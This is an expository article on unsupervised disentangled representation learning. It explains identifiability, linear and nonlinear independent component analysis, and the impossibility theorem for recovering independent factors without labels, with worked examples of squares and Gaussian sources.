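# Unsupervised disentanglement: the impossibility result and the identifiability of learned factors

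## What it means to recover the factors behind data

Disentangled representation learning tries to recover, from raw data, the separate quantities that produced the data, called factors of variation. For example, a photograph of a cup depends on the cup's position, size and colour, and on the direction of the light. Given many such photographs, a successful method would return one number per factor for each photograph. In the unsupervised version, the method receives only the photographs, without labels for the factors.

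Such a method can succeed only if the photographs determine the factors. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data, together with the stated assumptions, determines it. Econometricians were studying the identifiability of their models by 1950. Signal processing researchers began studying it in the 1990s for independent component analysis (ICA), the recovery of statistically independent sources from observed mixtures. For the neural-network methods of the 2010s, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data alone cannot determine which factors are the true ones. The result had circulated since 2018.

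### The generative setup

Most work on the problem assumes that data arise in two steps. The process first draws a list of factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) from a distribution P(z), called the prior. These factors are latent variables, meaning that they are not observed directly. The process then generates an observation x from z. In the simplest case, x = f(z), where f is a fixed function called the mixing function. More generally, the process draws x from a distribution P(x | z), which allows for noise such as camera grain. Many models also assume a factorised prior, under which the factors are statistically independent.

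The running example is adapted from Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. Each picture shows one white square on a black background. The square is centred at horizontal position p, and its size r is half its side length. The pixel at coordinates (a, b) is white when |a − p| ≤ r and |b| ≤ r, and black otherwise. Here z = (p, r), and f is the rule for colouring pixels. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels holds 4,096 values, all determined by p and r.

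A learning method uses the pictures to produce an encoder g, which maps each picture x to learned coordinates ẑ = g(x). We cannot inspect f, but we can still reason about the composite map h = g ∘ f, which takes the true factors to the learned coordinates. If the method recovered the factors perfectly, h would be the identity. Each weaker notion of success specifies which other maps h are acceptable.

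### Disentangled and entangled representations

Disentanglement has no generally accepted formal definition, as Locatello and colleagues point out, but most definitions share the intuition that a change in one true factor should change a single learned coordinate. The Jacobian of h, its table of partial derivatives, makes this precise. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the learned coordinate ẑᵢ changes when the true factor zⱼ changes and the other factors stay fixed. When there are as many coordinates as factors, a representation is disentangled if every row and every column has exactly one non-zero entry. It is entangled if some column has several, because a change in that factor then changes several coordinates. Locatello and colleagues call a representation completely entangled when all the entries are non-zero almost everywhere.

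Suppose an encoder returns ẑ = (2p, −r) for the square. The rows of the Jacobian are (2, 0) and (0, −1), so the representation is disentangled, even though the encoder doubles the position and flips the sign of the size. If the encoder instead returns ẑ = (p − r, p + r), the rows are (1, −1) and (1, 1), and the representation is completely entangled.

If each picture shows a square centered at horizontal position p with half-width r, its left edge is p − r and its right edge is p + r. These two edges describe the picture just as well as position and size do. Someone who took the edges to be the factors would call position and size entangled, since p is half the sum of the edges and r is half their difference. The "true factors" are therefore the ones used by the process that made the data. If a program picks a position and a size to draw each square, those are the true factors, and an encoder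 that returns the edges has failed to disentangle them, even if its output looks sensible.

Natural data seldom come with such code, and the list of factors can depend on the level of description. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) give the example of an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: ambient temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. An encoder that returns only temperature and current therefore loses no information. One that returns all four is equally correct, and the choice between them depends on how the result will be used.

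### Identifiability and its indeterminacies

Write θ for everything in a model that one could vary: the mixing function and, where the model leaves it open, the prior. Each θ implies a distribution pθ(x) over observations. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, define a model as identifiable if, for every pair of settings θ and θ′,

pθ(x) = pθ′(x) for all x implies θ = θ′.

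If this holds, a model that fits the distribution of the data perfectly also has the right prior and the right factors behind each observation. The condition is too strict for most purposes, so a weaker version replaces the conclusion θ = θ′ with θ ~ θ′, where ~ is a specified equivalence relation such as "the same up to the order of the factors". The definition concerns the full distribution of x, as if one had infinite data and a perfect fit. Here θ stands for functions, not the weights of the network that computes them, since many settings of the weights compute the same function.

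The square shows how identifiability fails. Suppose its position p and size r vary independently, each with a Gaussian distribution of the same spread, and the average size is large enough that negative sizes practically never occur. The two edges, p − r and p + r, then also have independent Gaussian distributions, because going from (p, r) to the edges is a 45-degree rotation and a change of scale, and rotation leaves a round Gaussian distribution unchanged. A program that picks a position and a size therefore produces every picture with the same probability as one that picks a left edge and a right edge, so nobody can tell from the pictures, however many there are, which program made them. Khemakhem and colleagues describe the general method, which is to rotate the latent variables and then undo the rotation as the first operation of the mixing function. The distribution of x stays the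 same, but the latent values behind each x change. Locatello and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond Gaussians to every factorised prior that has a density and at least two factors.

A model's indeterminacy is the set of transformations of its latent variables that the data cannot rule out. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) describes each model by this set and notes that if the model fixes the prior to one distribution, the set contains only maps that leave that distribution unchanged. The common kinds of indeterminacy are listed below, from mild to severe.

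| What stays undetermined | A possible output for the square | What one can still read off |
|---|---|---|
| Order and sign | (−r, p) | Each coordinate is one factor in its original units |
| Rescaling of each coordinate | (2p, −3r) | Each coordinate is one factor, in unknown units |
| Mixing within blocks of coordinates | If the square also had a hue and a brightness: two coordinates that mix p with r, and two that mix hue with brightness | Geometry is separate from colour, but no coordinate need be a single factor |
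| Rotation | ((p − r)/√2, (p + r)/√2) | Distances between pictures in factor space |
| Any invertible linear map | (2p + r, p − 3r) | A linear formula recovers each factor |
| Any invertible map | (p + r², r), or something far more tangled | All the information, in no usable form |

At best, the factors can be recovered except for their order and sign. Nelson and colleagues observe that there is no reasonable way to decide whether an object's horizontal position should run from left to right or from right to left. Rescaling often includes nonlinear rescaling. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines component-wise identifiability as ẑⱼ = ψⱼ(z_π(j)), where π reorders the factors and each ψⱼ is an invertible function of one variable. The block-level version replaces single factors with groups. The rows of the table do not all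 nest inside one another. For example, every rotation is a linear map, but a block map can be nonlinear and cannot mix position with hue.

How much an indeterminacy matters depends on how the representation is used. Fixing the representation only up to a linear map doesn't hurt predictions of the square's size with a linear formula, but treating coordinate 2 as "size" requires the identifiability described in one of the first two rows.

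### Statistical and structural identifiability

Nelson and colleagues distinguish two properties that claims of recovery often conflate. A method has statistical identifiability if independent training runs give the same representation, up to a simple transformation. It has structural identifiability if the learned representation matches the true factors of the process that generated the data, again up to a simple transformation. The formal definitions use a group H of permitted transformations, such as reorderings and rescalings. Statistical identifiability requires that, for any two encoders g₁ and g₂ that minimise the training objective, some k in H satisfies g₁ = k ∘ g₂. Structural identifiability requires that, for every such encoder g, some k in H satisfies k ∘ g = u, where u is the function that returns the true factors of each observation.

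If a method trained on pictures of a square returns the square's left and right edges on every run, in any order, it has statistical identifiability up to order. But if the pictures were generated by choosing the square's position and size, the method lacks structural identifiability up to order and rescaling. It gives the same wrong factors on every run, because each edge depends on both position and size.

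If every run recovers the true factors up to a transformation in H, the runs also agree with each other up to a transformation in H. Suppose k₁ ∘ g₁ = u and k₂ ∘ g₂ = u, with k₁ and k₂ in H. Then k₁ ∘ g₁ = k₂ ∘ g₂, so g₁ = k₁⁻¹ ∘ k₂ ∘ g₂. Because H is a group, it contains k₁⁻¹ ∘ k₂. Structural identifiability thus implies statistical identifiability, and if two runs disagree by more than H allows, at least one has failed to recover the true factors. With small errors, the runs still agree approximately. If H contains only rotations and reflections, and each run is within a distance δ of the truth after the best such transformation, then any two runs are within 2δ of each other after the best such transformation between them.

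Nelson and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two properties with ordinary regression. Suppose y depends on x through a curve, and an analyst fits a straight line. Given enough data, least squares returns the same line every time, so the line is statistically identifiable, but it is not the curve. They trace the two ideas to different fields. The textbook definition in statistics requires only that different parameter values imply different distributions. The econometric definition of Koopmans and Reiersøl, from 1950, also assumes that one of the model's own structures generated the data. A researcher can check agreement between runs by training twice, and many later theorems about trained networks concern this kind of agreement. Establishing agreement with the truth requires an assumption about the world or access to the factors themselves.

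### Variational autoencoders

Most unsupervised disentanglement methods build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes an observation x and outputs a mean and a variance for each latent variable; together these define a Gaussian distribution q(z | x). Training draws a sample z from that distribution, and the decoder turns the sample into a distribution p(x | z) over observations. An optimiser adjusts both networks to maximise

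E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

where E averages over samples z from the encoder. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another, and subtracting it keeps the encoder's output close to the prior p(z), typically a standard Gaussian. The whole expression is a lower bound on log p(x), so raising it pushes the model towards the distribution of the real data. To pass gradients through the random draw, training computes the sample as the mean plus the standard deviation times a random number from a fixed Gaussian. After training, researchers usually take the encoder's mean as the representation. The objective contains no term for the true factors. Even a VAE that fits pictures of squares perfectly has matched only p(x), and without identifiability its two latent variables could be position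 and size, or the edges, or another mixture.

### Measuring recovery

Recovery is usually measured by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) credits this use of the MCC to Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016. The MCC is the average absolute correlation between true factors and learned coordinates, under the one-to-one matching that makes this average highest. Suppose the first learned coordinate correlates 0.10 with position and 0.95 with size, and the second correlates 0.90 with position and 0.20 with size. Matching the first coordinate to position and the second to size gives an average of 0.15. The opposite matching gives (0.95 + 0.90)/2 = 0.925, which is the MCC. The score therefore doesn't depend on the order or signs of the learned coordinates. If rank correlation replaces ordinary correlation,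 the score is also unaffected by nonlinear rescalings that are always increasing or always decreasing.

The MCC of an entangled representation is usually well above zero. In the Gaussian example, each edge has a correlation of about 0.71 with both position and size, so their MCC is about 0.71. R² measures the share of the variation in the true factors that a linear formula can predict from the learned coordinates. The edges have an R² of 1 because linear formulas recover position and size exactly. R² therefore tests recovery up to a linear map, while MCC tests recovery of individual factors. Both are still used, for example in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026).

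A high MCC can also mislead. Joshi and colleagues proved that when the true factors correlate strongly, MCC approaches 1 even for an encoder that mixes them. For example, an encoder that returns (2p + r, p + 2r) for position p and size r scores 0.89 if the factors are independent and have equal spread. If their correlation is 0.9, the same encoder scores 0.99, because a mixture of two strongly correlated quantities correlates strongly with each. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) makes a similar criticism of both MCC and R² when some factors cause others. In simulations, Joshi and colleagues also found that an encoder that kept one factor out of ten and dropped the rest still scored 1.0, because MCC averages only over matched pairs. Random noise scored 0.83 when the representation had half as many coordinates as there were samples, since among many noisy coordinates some will match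 any factor by chance.

MCC, R² and the more specialised disentanglement scores all need the true factors as labels. Researchers can therefore compute them for synthetic pictures in which they chose the objects' positions and sizes, but not for photographs whose factors nobody has recorded.

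## Linear and nonlinear mixtures of independent sources (1994–1999)

By the 1990s, signal processing researchers had proved that the data determine the factors when the mixing function is linear, meaning each observed value is a weighted sum of the factors. The usual example, which Hyvarinen and Oja (2000) use in a tutorial, is a room where several people talk at once while several microphones record them. Each microphone picks up every voice, some louder than others, and the task is to recover the separate voices from the recordings alone.

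The ICA literature calls the factors sources and writes them s = (s₁, …, sₙ). The linear model is x = As, where x is the vector of n recordings and the mixing matrix A is an invertible n by n matrix of unknown weights. The sources are statistically independent, and there is no noise. The recordings do not determine the order or scale of the sources. For example, doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves every recording unchanged. By convention, each source has mean zero and variance one.

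### What correlations leave open

The covariances of the recordings partly determine A. Whitening, a linear transformation computed from these covariances, makes the recordings uncorrelated with variance one. The whitened recordings y equal Us, where U is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection). The covariances contain no information about U, because the entries of Us are uncorrelated with variance one for every orthogonal U. With two sources, A has four unknown entries but the covariance matrix has only three distinct ones, which leaves the angle of the rotation undetermined.

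If the sources are Gaussian, nothing else in the data reveals the angle. The density of n independent standard Gaussians is (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−‖s‖²/2), which depends only on the distance ‖s‖ from the origin. Rotation preserves that distance, so y has the same density as s for every U. Users of classical factor analysis, which models data as linear mixtures of Gaussian factors, have long known that they can rotate the factors without changing the fit (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023, *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*).

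### Why non-Gaussian sources are recoverable

In *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (1994), Comon looked for the linear transformation that makes the outputs as independent as possible, rather than merely uncorrelated. He showed that if at most one source is Gaussian, this transformation recovers the sources up to order and scale. Theis notes in *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* that Comon relied on a theorem Darmois and Skitovich had proved in the 1950s. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a non-zero weight in both must be Gaussian.

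Theis gave a much simpler proof in 2004, based on the second derivatives of the log density, and Hyvärinen and colleagues use the same idea. For two sources with smooth densities that are positive everywhere, it takes a few lines. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent, and so are the outputs of a rotation by an angle θ:

y₁ = s₁ cos θ − s₂ sin θ, y₂ = s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ.

Write ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for the logarithms of the densities of s₁ and s₂. Rotation does not stretch space, so the log density of y is ℓ₁(s₁) + ℓ₂(s₂), with s₁ = y₁ cos θ + y₂ sin θ and s₂ = −y₁ sin θ + y₂ cos θ. Because y₁ and y₂ are independent, the same log density is also a function of y₁ alone plus a function of y₂ alone. Its mixed derivative with respect to y₁ and y₂ must then be zero everywhere. By the chain rule, this means that

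sin θ cos θ [ℓ₁″(s₁) − ℓ₂″(s₂)] = 0 for all s₁ and s₂.

If sin θ cos θ = 0, the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees, and the rotation only swaps the sources or flips their signs. At any other angle, ℓ₁″(s₁) = ℓ₂″(s₂) for every pair of values. Since s₁ can vary while s₂ stays fixed, both sides must equal the same constant. The log-densities ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are then quadratic, which makes both densities Gaussian. A rotation can therefore mix two independent sources into two independent outputs only if both sources are Gaussian. When a larger mixture contains several Gaussian sources, the non-Gaussian ones are still recoverable, and only the Gaussian ones stay mixed with each other.

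Suppose a data set lists the left and right edges of each square, measured in pixels from the middle of the picture. This time position p is uniform between −5 and 5, and half-width r is uniform between 10 and 20. The edges p − r and p + r are uncorrelated, as in the Gaussian case, but not independent. The left edge is at −25 only when p = −5 and r = 20, so the right edge must then be at 15. When the left edge is at −15, the right edge can be anywhere from 5 to 25. The only rotations of the edges that give independent coordinates recover position and half-width, up to order and sign.

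An algorithm needs a way to measure dependence. Comon used mutual information, which is zero only for independent variables, and approximated it with cumulants, statistics that extend the mean and variance to higher powers of the data. One such statistic, excess kurtosis, is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. If two independent sources both have excess kurtosis κ, then y₁ has excess kurtosis κ(cos⁴ θ + sin⁴ θ). For the square, this is −1.2 for position or size and −0.6 for either edge. Mixing brings the distribution closer to a Gaussian, consistent with the central limit theorem, so an algorithm can find the sources by rotating the whitened data until the outputs are as far from Gaussian as possible.

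Hyvarinen and Oja describe uses of the method such as removing artefacts from recordings of brain activity and finding hidden factors in financial time series. Recovering the sources of a linear mixture does not strictly require independence. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) replaces it with the weaker assumption that the value of one source does not affect the mean of another. Having at most one Gaussian source is then no longer enough, and the sources' cumulants must satisfy more complicated conditions.

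### Nonlinear mixtures

The pixels of a picture do not depend linearly on an object's position. The obvious extension of ICA keeps the independent sources and lets x = f(s), where f is any smooth invertible function. Researchers could then look for a nonlinear transformation of x with independent outputs. *Self-Organizing Maps for Independent Component Analysis* (1997) did this by fitting a flexible rectangular grid to the data. The data points spread roughly evenly over the fitted grid, and two coordinates distributed uniformly over a rectangle are independent. The grid coordinates therefore approximate a "nonlinear ICA", but this argument doesn't show that they recover the original sources.

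Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that no such connection exists in general. If the mixing functions are unrestricted, infinitely many solutions always exist. Their proof includes a procedure that turns any data with a density into independent outputs. For two observed variables, it works as follows.

1. Compute u₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁), the fraction of observations whose first variable is at most x₁. This is the cumulative distribution function of the first variable, evaluated at x₁. The output u₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, since 30% of observations lie below the 30th percentile, and likewise for every other percentage.
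2. Compute u₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁), the same fraction for the second variable, but only among observations with the same value of x₁. By the same reasoning, u₂ is uniform within each such group. Its distribution is therefore the same whatever x₁ is, so u₂ is independent of x₁ and also of u₁.

With more variables, the third output is the rank of x₃ among observations that share both x₁ and x₂, and so on. The procedure is reversible, since u₁ determines x₁, and x₁ and u₂ together determine x₂. Its inverse is therefore a mixing function that reproduces the distribution of the data exactly from independent uniform sources. The procedure works the same way however the data arose, so its outputs are independent whether or not they are related to the true sources.

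Suppose the sources s₁ and s₂ are independent standard Gaussians, with x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₁ + s₂. Let Φ be the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. If the procedure starts with x₁, the first output is Φ(s₁). Given x₁, the variable x₂ is Gaussian with mean x₁ and variance 1, so the second output is Φ(x₂ − x₁) = Φ(s₂). If the procedure starts with x₂, which has variance 2, the first output is Φ(x₂/√2). Given x₂, the variable x₁ is Gaussian with mean x₂/2 and variance 1/2, so the second output is Φ(√2(x₁ − x₂/2)) = Φ((s₁ − s₂)/√2).

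| Starting variable | First output | Second output | Outputs for s = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Φ(s₁) | Φ(s₂) | (0.841, 0.500) |
| x₂ | Φ((s₁ + s₂)/√2) | Φ((s₁ − s₂)/√2) | (0.760, 0.760) |

Both rows produce independent uniform outputs over the whole data set, but each output depends on a single source in the first row and mixes the two sources in the second. Starting with x₁ works only because x₁ happens to equal s₁, which nobody could learn from the data. For most mixing functions, neither order would separate the sources.

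The sources in this example are Gaussian, so even linear ICA could not have separated them. The edges of the uniform squares are a harder case, because linear ICA does recover position and size from them. A square with p = −2 and r = 18 has edges at −20 and 16. The left edge is at −20 or further left in 12.5% of squares. Among squares whose left edge is at −20, the right edge is uniform between 10 and 20. The procedure therefore returns (0.125, 0.6), while the ranks of the true position and size are (0.3, 0.8). Changing only the position changes both outputs, even though the outputs are exactly independent across the data set.

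The proof for linear mixtures fails here because it assumes the same angle θ for every observation. A nonlinear function can rotate the coordinates by a different amount at each point, so it can remove the dependence without separating the sources.

Knowing the distributions of the sources does not help either. A one-variable function can give a uniform output any other distribution, so false sources can have the same individual distributions as the true ones and still be independent. Each way of transforming the data before the procedure starts, such as replacing x₁ with a combination of x₁ and x₂, generally leads to a different set of independent outputs. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the consequence absurd, since independence alone would allow any observed variable to count as one of the sources. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent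 component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998), a conference paper that preceded the full result, had already contrasted these indeterminacies with the trivial ones of the linear case.

### Why progress was slow after 1999

The basic construction predates nonlinear ICA. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace it to a 1952 paper by Darmois and describe the 1999 version as a slight generalisation. They also write that the lack of identifiability hampered research on the nonlinear problem. A better algorithm could not solve this, because even with unlimited data, an algorithm could produce perfectly independent outputs that were not the sources. Non-Gaussianity, which had solved the linear problem, did not help.

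Some researchers restricted the mixing function instead. Hyvarinen and Pajunen gave a unique solution, up to rotation, for two sources and a conformal (angle-preserving) mixing function, under some further assumptions. In 2002 Eriksson and Koivunen, in *Blind Identifiability of Class of Nonlinear Instantaneous ICA Models*, proved identifiability for functions that satisfy an addition theorem, meaning that f(a + b) can be computed from f(a) and f(b). The exponential function is an example, since the product of two positive signals is the exponential of the sum of their logarithms. Other work allowed each sensor to distort a linear mixture in its own way. These results covered some engineering problems, but not how an object's position and size determine a picture. Other researchers used general mixing functions and favored simple ones, which could work well in simulations but did not guarantee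 that the simplest solution was the true one.

The 1999 result also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, so their order carries no information. Speech recordings do not fit this assumption, and researchers had been using the time structure of signals for linear mixtures since the early 1990s. Extending the idea to general nonlinear mixtures took much longer. Hyvärinen and colleagues say that a 2014 paper by Sprekeler and others probably gave the first identifiability proof of this kind, though it required every source to have different statistics over time. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen describes the method he and Morioka published in 2016 as the first of their approaches with a proof that it recovers the sources.

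By then, many researchers were training VAEs, usually on unordered observations. Hyvärinen and colleagues find the customary Gaussian prior a curious choice, because it adds the rotation problem of factor analysis to the problems that nonlinear mixing already causes.

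## The impossibility theorem for unsupervised disentanglement (2018)

By 2018, the leading methods for unsupervised disentanglement were VAEs with an extra penalty in the training objective. The β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number β greater than 1, which pushes the encoder's output harder towards the factorised prior and limits how much information the latent variables carry. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise the total correlation of the latent variables, which is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the product of their individual distributions. This is zero only if the variables are independent. Locatello and colleagues say these methods all try to make the latent variables independent across the data set, in the expectation that this encourages disentanglement. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello, Bauer and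 colleagues also give the intuition for limiting the information, that the true factors should be the most efficient compression of a picture that still allows a good reconstruction.

Khemakhem and colleagues point out that the β-VAE and its extensions had no guarantee of identifiability. The 1999 result on nonlinear mixtures also gave a reason for doubt, since it showed that independent outputs need not be the sources. Locatello and colleagues confirmed this doubt with a theorem about disentanglement.

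### The theorem

Let d > 1, and let z follow any distribution P that has a density of the form p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). Then there is an infinite family of bijective functions f, each from the support of z to itself, such that

∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j, and

P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for all u in the support of z.

The support is the set of values z can take, and a bijective function matches these values one to one, so f loses no information. The condition on the derivatives means that z and f(z) are completely entangled. The condition on the probabilities means that z and f(z) have the same distribution, so the coordinates of f(z) are also independent and have the same individual distributions as the true factors.

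The theorem assumes at least two factors because a single factor has nothing to mix with. It also assumes that the factors have a density, which excludes factors with a few discrete values, such as an object's shape. But discrete factors can sometimes still be mixed without changing their distribution. For example, if two independent factors each take ten equally likely values, any permutation of the hundred combinations leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

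### The proof

The proof builds f in four steps. As before, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian.

1. Replace each factor by its rank, gᵢ(zᵢ) = P(Zᵢ ≤ zᵢ), where Zᵢ is a fresh draw of the factor. The ranks are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply Φ⁻¹ to each rank. The results are independent standard Gaussians.
3. Multiply the vector of Gaussians by an orthogonal matrix A that has no zero entry. The results are still independent standard Gaussians, because their covariance matrix is AAᵀ, the identity.
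4. Apply Φ to each coordinate and then the inverse of gᵢ. This undoes steps 1 and 2 and gives each coordinate the distribution of the original factor.

Every step is reversible and the last one restores the original distribution, so f is a bijection and f(z) has the same distribution as z. Steps 1, 2 and 4 act on each coordinate separately, so by the chain rule the derivative of fᵢ with respect to uⱼ is the entry Aᵢⱼ multiplied by derivatives of increasing one-variable functions. Those derivatives are positive almost everywhere and Aᵢⱼ is not zero, so the product is nonzero almost everywhere.

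For the matrices, Locatello and colleagues use Householder transformations, A = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector. Such a matrix is always orthogonal, because (I − 2vvᵀ)(I − 2vvᵀ) = I − 4vvᵀ + 4v(vᵀv)vᵀ = I. Its diagonal entries are 1 − 2vᵢ² and its other entries are −2vᵢvⱼ. (The published proof omits the factor 2 in the off-diagonal entries, which doesn't affect the argument.) No entry is zero as long as no vᵢ is 0 and no vᵢ² is ½. To guarantee this, they choose a number α between 0 and ½, set v₁² = α, and divide the remaining 1 − α equally among the other squares. With three factors and α = 1/3, for example, the diagonal entries are 1/3 and all the others are −2/3. Each α gives a different matrix, so there are infinitely many.

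If the factors are standard Gaussians, steps 1 and 2 cancel with step 4, and f is multiplication by A. The familiar rotation problem of Gaussian factors is therefore a special case. Factors with other distributions must be transformed to Gaussians before the rotation, because rotating them directly can make the coordinates dependent, as with the edges of the uniform squares.

### An example with two uniform factors

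Suppose two factors are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and A is a rotation by 45 degrees. Step 1 then changes nothing, and

f₁(z) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(z₁) − Φ⁻¹(z₂))/√2), f₂(z) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(z₁) + Φ⁻¹(z₂))/√2).

For z = (0.9, 0.2), the corresponding Gaussian values are 1.282 and −0.842. The rotation turns them into 1.501 and 0.311, and Φ turns these into (0.933, 0.622). If only the first factor changes, from 0.9 to 0.5, its Gaussian value becomes 0 and the rotated values become 0.595 and −0.595. The result is (0.724, 0.276), so both new coordinates have changed.

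The Jacobian of f at (0.9, 0.2) has rows (0.52, −0.33) and (1.53, 0.96), so all four entries are non-zero. Its determinant is 1 because a map that leaves a uniform distribution unchanged can't stretch or shrink areas.

The theorem requires only that the derivatives are not zero, so some members of the family mix the factors very little. For two factors, α = 0.001 gives a matrix with 0.998 and −0.998 on the diagonal and −0.063 elsewhere, which does little more than reverse the direction of the second factor. The 45-degree rotation mixes the factors the most. Each coordinate of f(z) then has a correlation of about 0.69 in absolute value with each true factor, so the MCC is also about 0.69.

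### Two models with the same observations

In the earlier example, each square has a position p uniform between −5 and 5 and a half-width r uniform between 10 and 20, so the pair (0.9, 0.2) corresponds to p = 4 and r = 12. Two different programs can draw these squares. The direct program picks p and r and colours the pixels. The scrambled program picks two numbers p̂ and r̂ from the same two uniform distributions, applies the inverse of f to obtain p and r, and then colours the pixels in the same way. Since f leaves the distribution unchanged, its inverse does too. Each picture is therefore equally likely under both programs, but they assign different factors to it.

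| Picture | Factors in the direct program (p, r) | Factors in the scrambled program (p̂, r̂) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 12) | (4.33, 16.22) |
| B | (0, 12) | (2.24, 12.76) |
| C | (0.87, 15.87) | (0, 16.22) |

Going from picture A to picture B changes one factor of the direct program and both factors of the scrambled program. Going from A to C changes both factors of the direct program and one factor of the scrambled program. An encoder that returns position and half-width is disentangled if the direct program made the pictures, but completely entangled if the scrambled program made them, because changing p̂ alone then changes both of the encoder's outputs.

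The general argument has the same form. Suppose a generative model has a factorised prior p(z) and a distribution P(x | z), and a method finds a representation r(x) that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z. Define ẑ = f(z), and let a new model generate x from ẑ by computing z = f⁻¹(ẑ) and then drawing from P(x | z). The new model has the same prior and gives the same distribution of x. But f⁻¹ is also completely entangled, since it is f with Aᵀ in place of A, so changing one coordinate of ẑ changes every coordinate of z and therefore every coordinate of r(x). A method that receives only x cannot distinguish the two models, so its representation must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

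The argument holds however the observations arise from z, so it covers noisy images as well as clean ones. Giving the method the exact prior would not help, because both models have the same prior. A penalty on total correlation would not help by itself either, because the factors have zero total correlation in both models.

More data do not help either, because even infinitely many observations reveal only the distribution P(x), which the two models share. Locatello and colleagues contrast this with supervised learning, where a simple method such as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new example by its most similar labelled examples, can approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow.

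### Was the result new?

Specialists in ICA had known for decades that independence does not determine the sources of a nonlinear mixture. About six months before the theorem appeared, *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* described the general nonlinear model as "seriously unidentifiable" when the observations are independent draws from one distribution. Hyvärinen and colleagues later called the theorem "a slight variation" on the construction Darmois published in 1952.

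The ideas behind the proof were not new either. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) credits earlier ICA work with two general ways of constructing false solutions. One is the Darmois construction, and the other uses measure-preserving transformations, which mix the factors but leave their distribution unchanged. The function f in the theorem is such a transformation. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, call it the "rotated-Gaussian" map and treat it as a particularly instructive example of its class. Khemakhem and colleagues present the proof as well known in a supplement, where they follow the same steps of converting each factor to its rank and then to a Gaussian, applying a rotation, and reversing the conversions.

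Locatello and colleagues conceded much of this in the original paper. They wrote that the result may not surprise readers who know the literature on ICA or causality, because after observing x, one can construct infinitely many generative models with the same distribution of x, and any of them could be the true one. They claimed that their main novelty was the explicit construction of latent spaces that are completely entangled with each other. They also stressed that the construction works for distributions that change under rotation, such as the uniform, as well as for Gaussians, where the result is intuitive.

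The claim holds up when the theorem is compared with Darmois's construction. The first output of that construction depends only on the first observed variable, so the Jacobian from observations to outputs is lower triangular. The outputs can even be the true sources, as they were when x₁ equalled s₁. The 1999 argument therefore shows that independent outputs can be wrong, while the function f in the theorem guarantees an alternative in which every factor affects every coordinate. The theorem adds less to the older work on measure-preserving maps. Locatello and colleagues mostly added a precise statement in the terms that disentanglement researchers were using, for the factorised priors in those researchers' VAEs.

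### Priors that are not factorised

The proof covers only factorised priors, but real factors are often dependent. Large objects may tend to appear in the middle of a photograph, for instance, and one might hope that such a dependence would reveal the factors. In a footnote, Locatello and colleagues said they expected a similar result for other priors, and they repeated the footnote in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of the paper.

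Khemakhem and colleagues show that it does not. They prove that a model is unidentifiable whenever its prior is unconditional, meaning that the prior does not depend on any other observed variable. Their proof relies on the 1999 theorem of Hyvarinen and Pajunen, which they apply to the latent variables instead of the observations. The 1999 procedure, followed by Φ⁻¹ on each output, gives a transformation g that turns z into independent standard Gaussians, however dependent the factors are. One can then rotate the Gaussians with an orthogonal matrix M and undo g:

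z′ = g⁻¹(M g(z)).

The new latent variables z′ have the same distribution as z, including all the dependences between the factors.

For example, suppose two factors are standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.6. The transformation g keeps z₁ and replaces z₂ with (z₂ − 0.6z₁)/0.8, which is a standard Gaussian independent of z₁. For z = (1, 0), this gives (1, −0.75). Rotating by 45 degrees gives (1.237, 0.177), and undoing g gives z′ = (1.237, 0.884). If z₂ alone rises from 0 to 1, z′ becomes (0.354, 1.061), so both coordinates change. Over many draws, the coordinates of z′ are again standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.6.

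Khemakhem and colleagues call their result much more general than those of three earlier papers, including one by Locatello and colleagues. They describe the earlier results as showing that rotation does not change a VAE's objective when the prior is the same in all directions. This understates the 2018 theorem, which already covered every factorised density. Their result goes further by covering dependent factors, but they do not claim that z′ is completely entangled with z for every prior, only that it is a different, generally nonlinear mixture with the same distribution.

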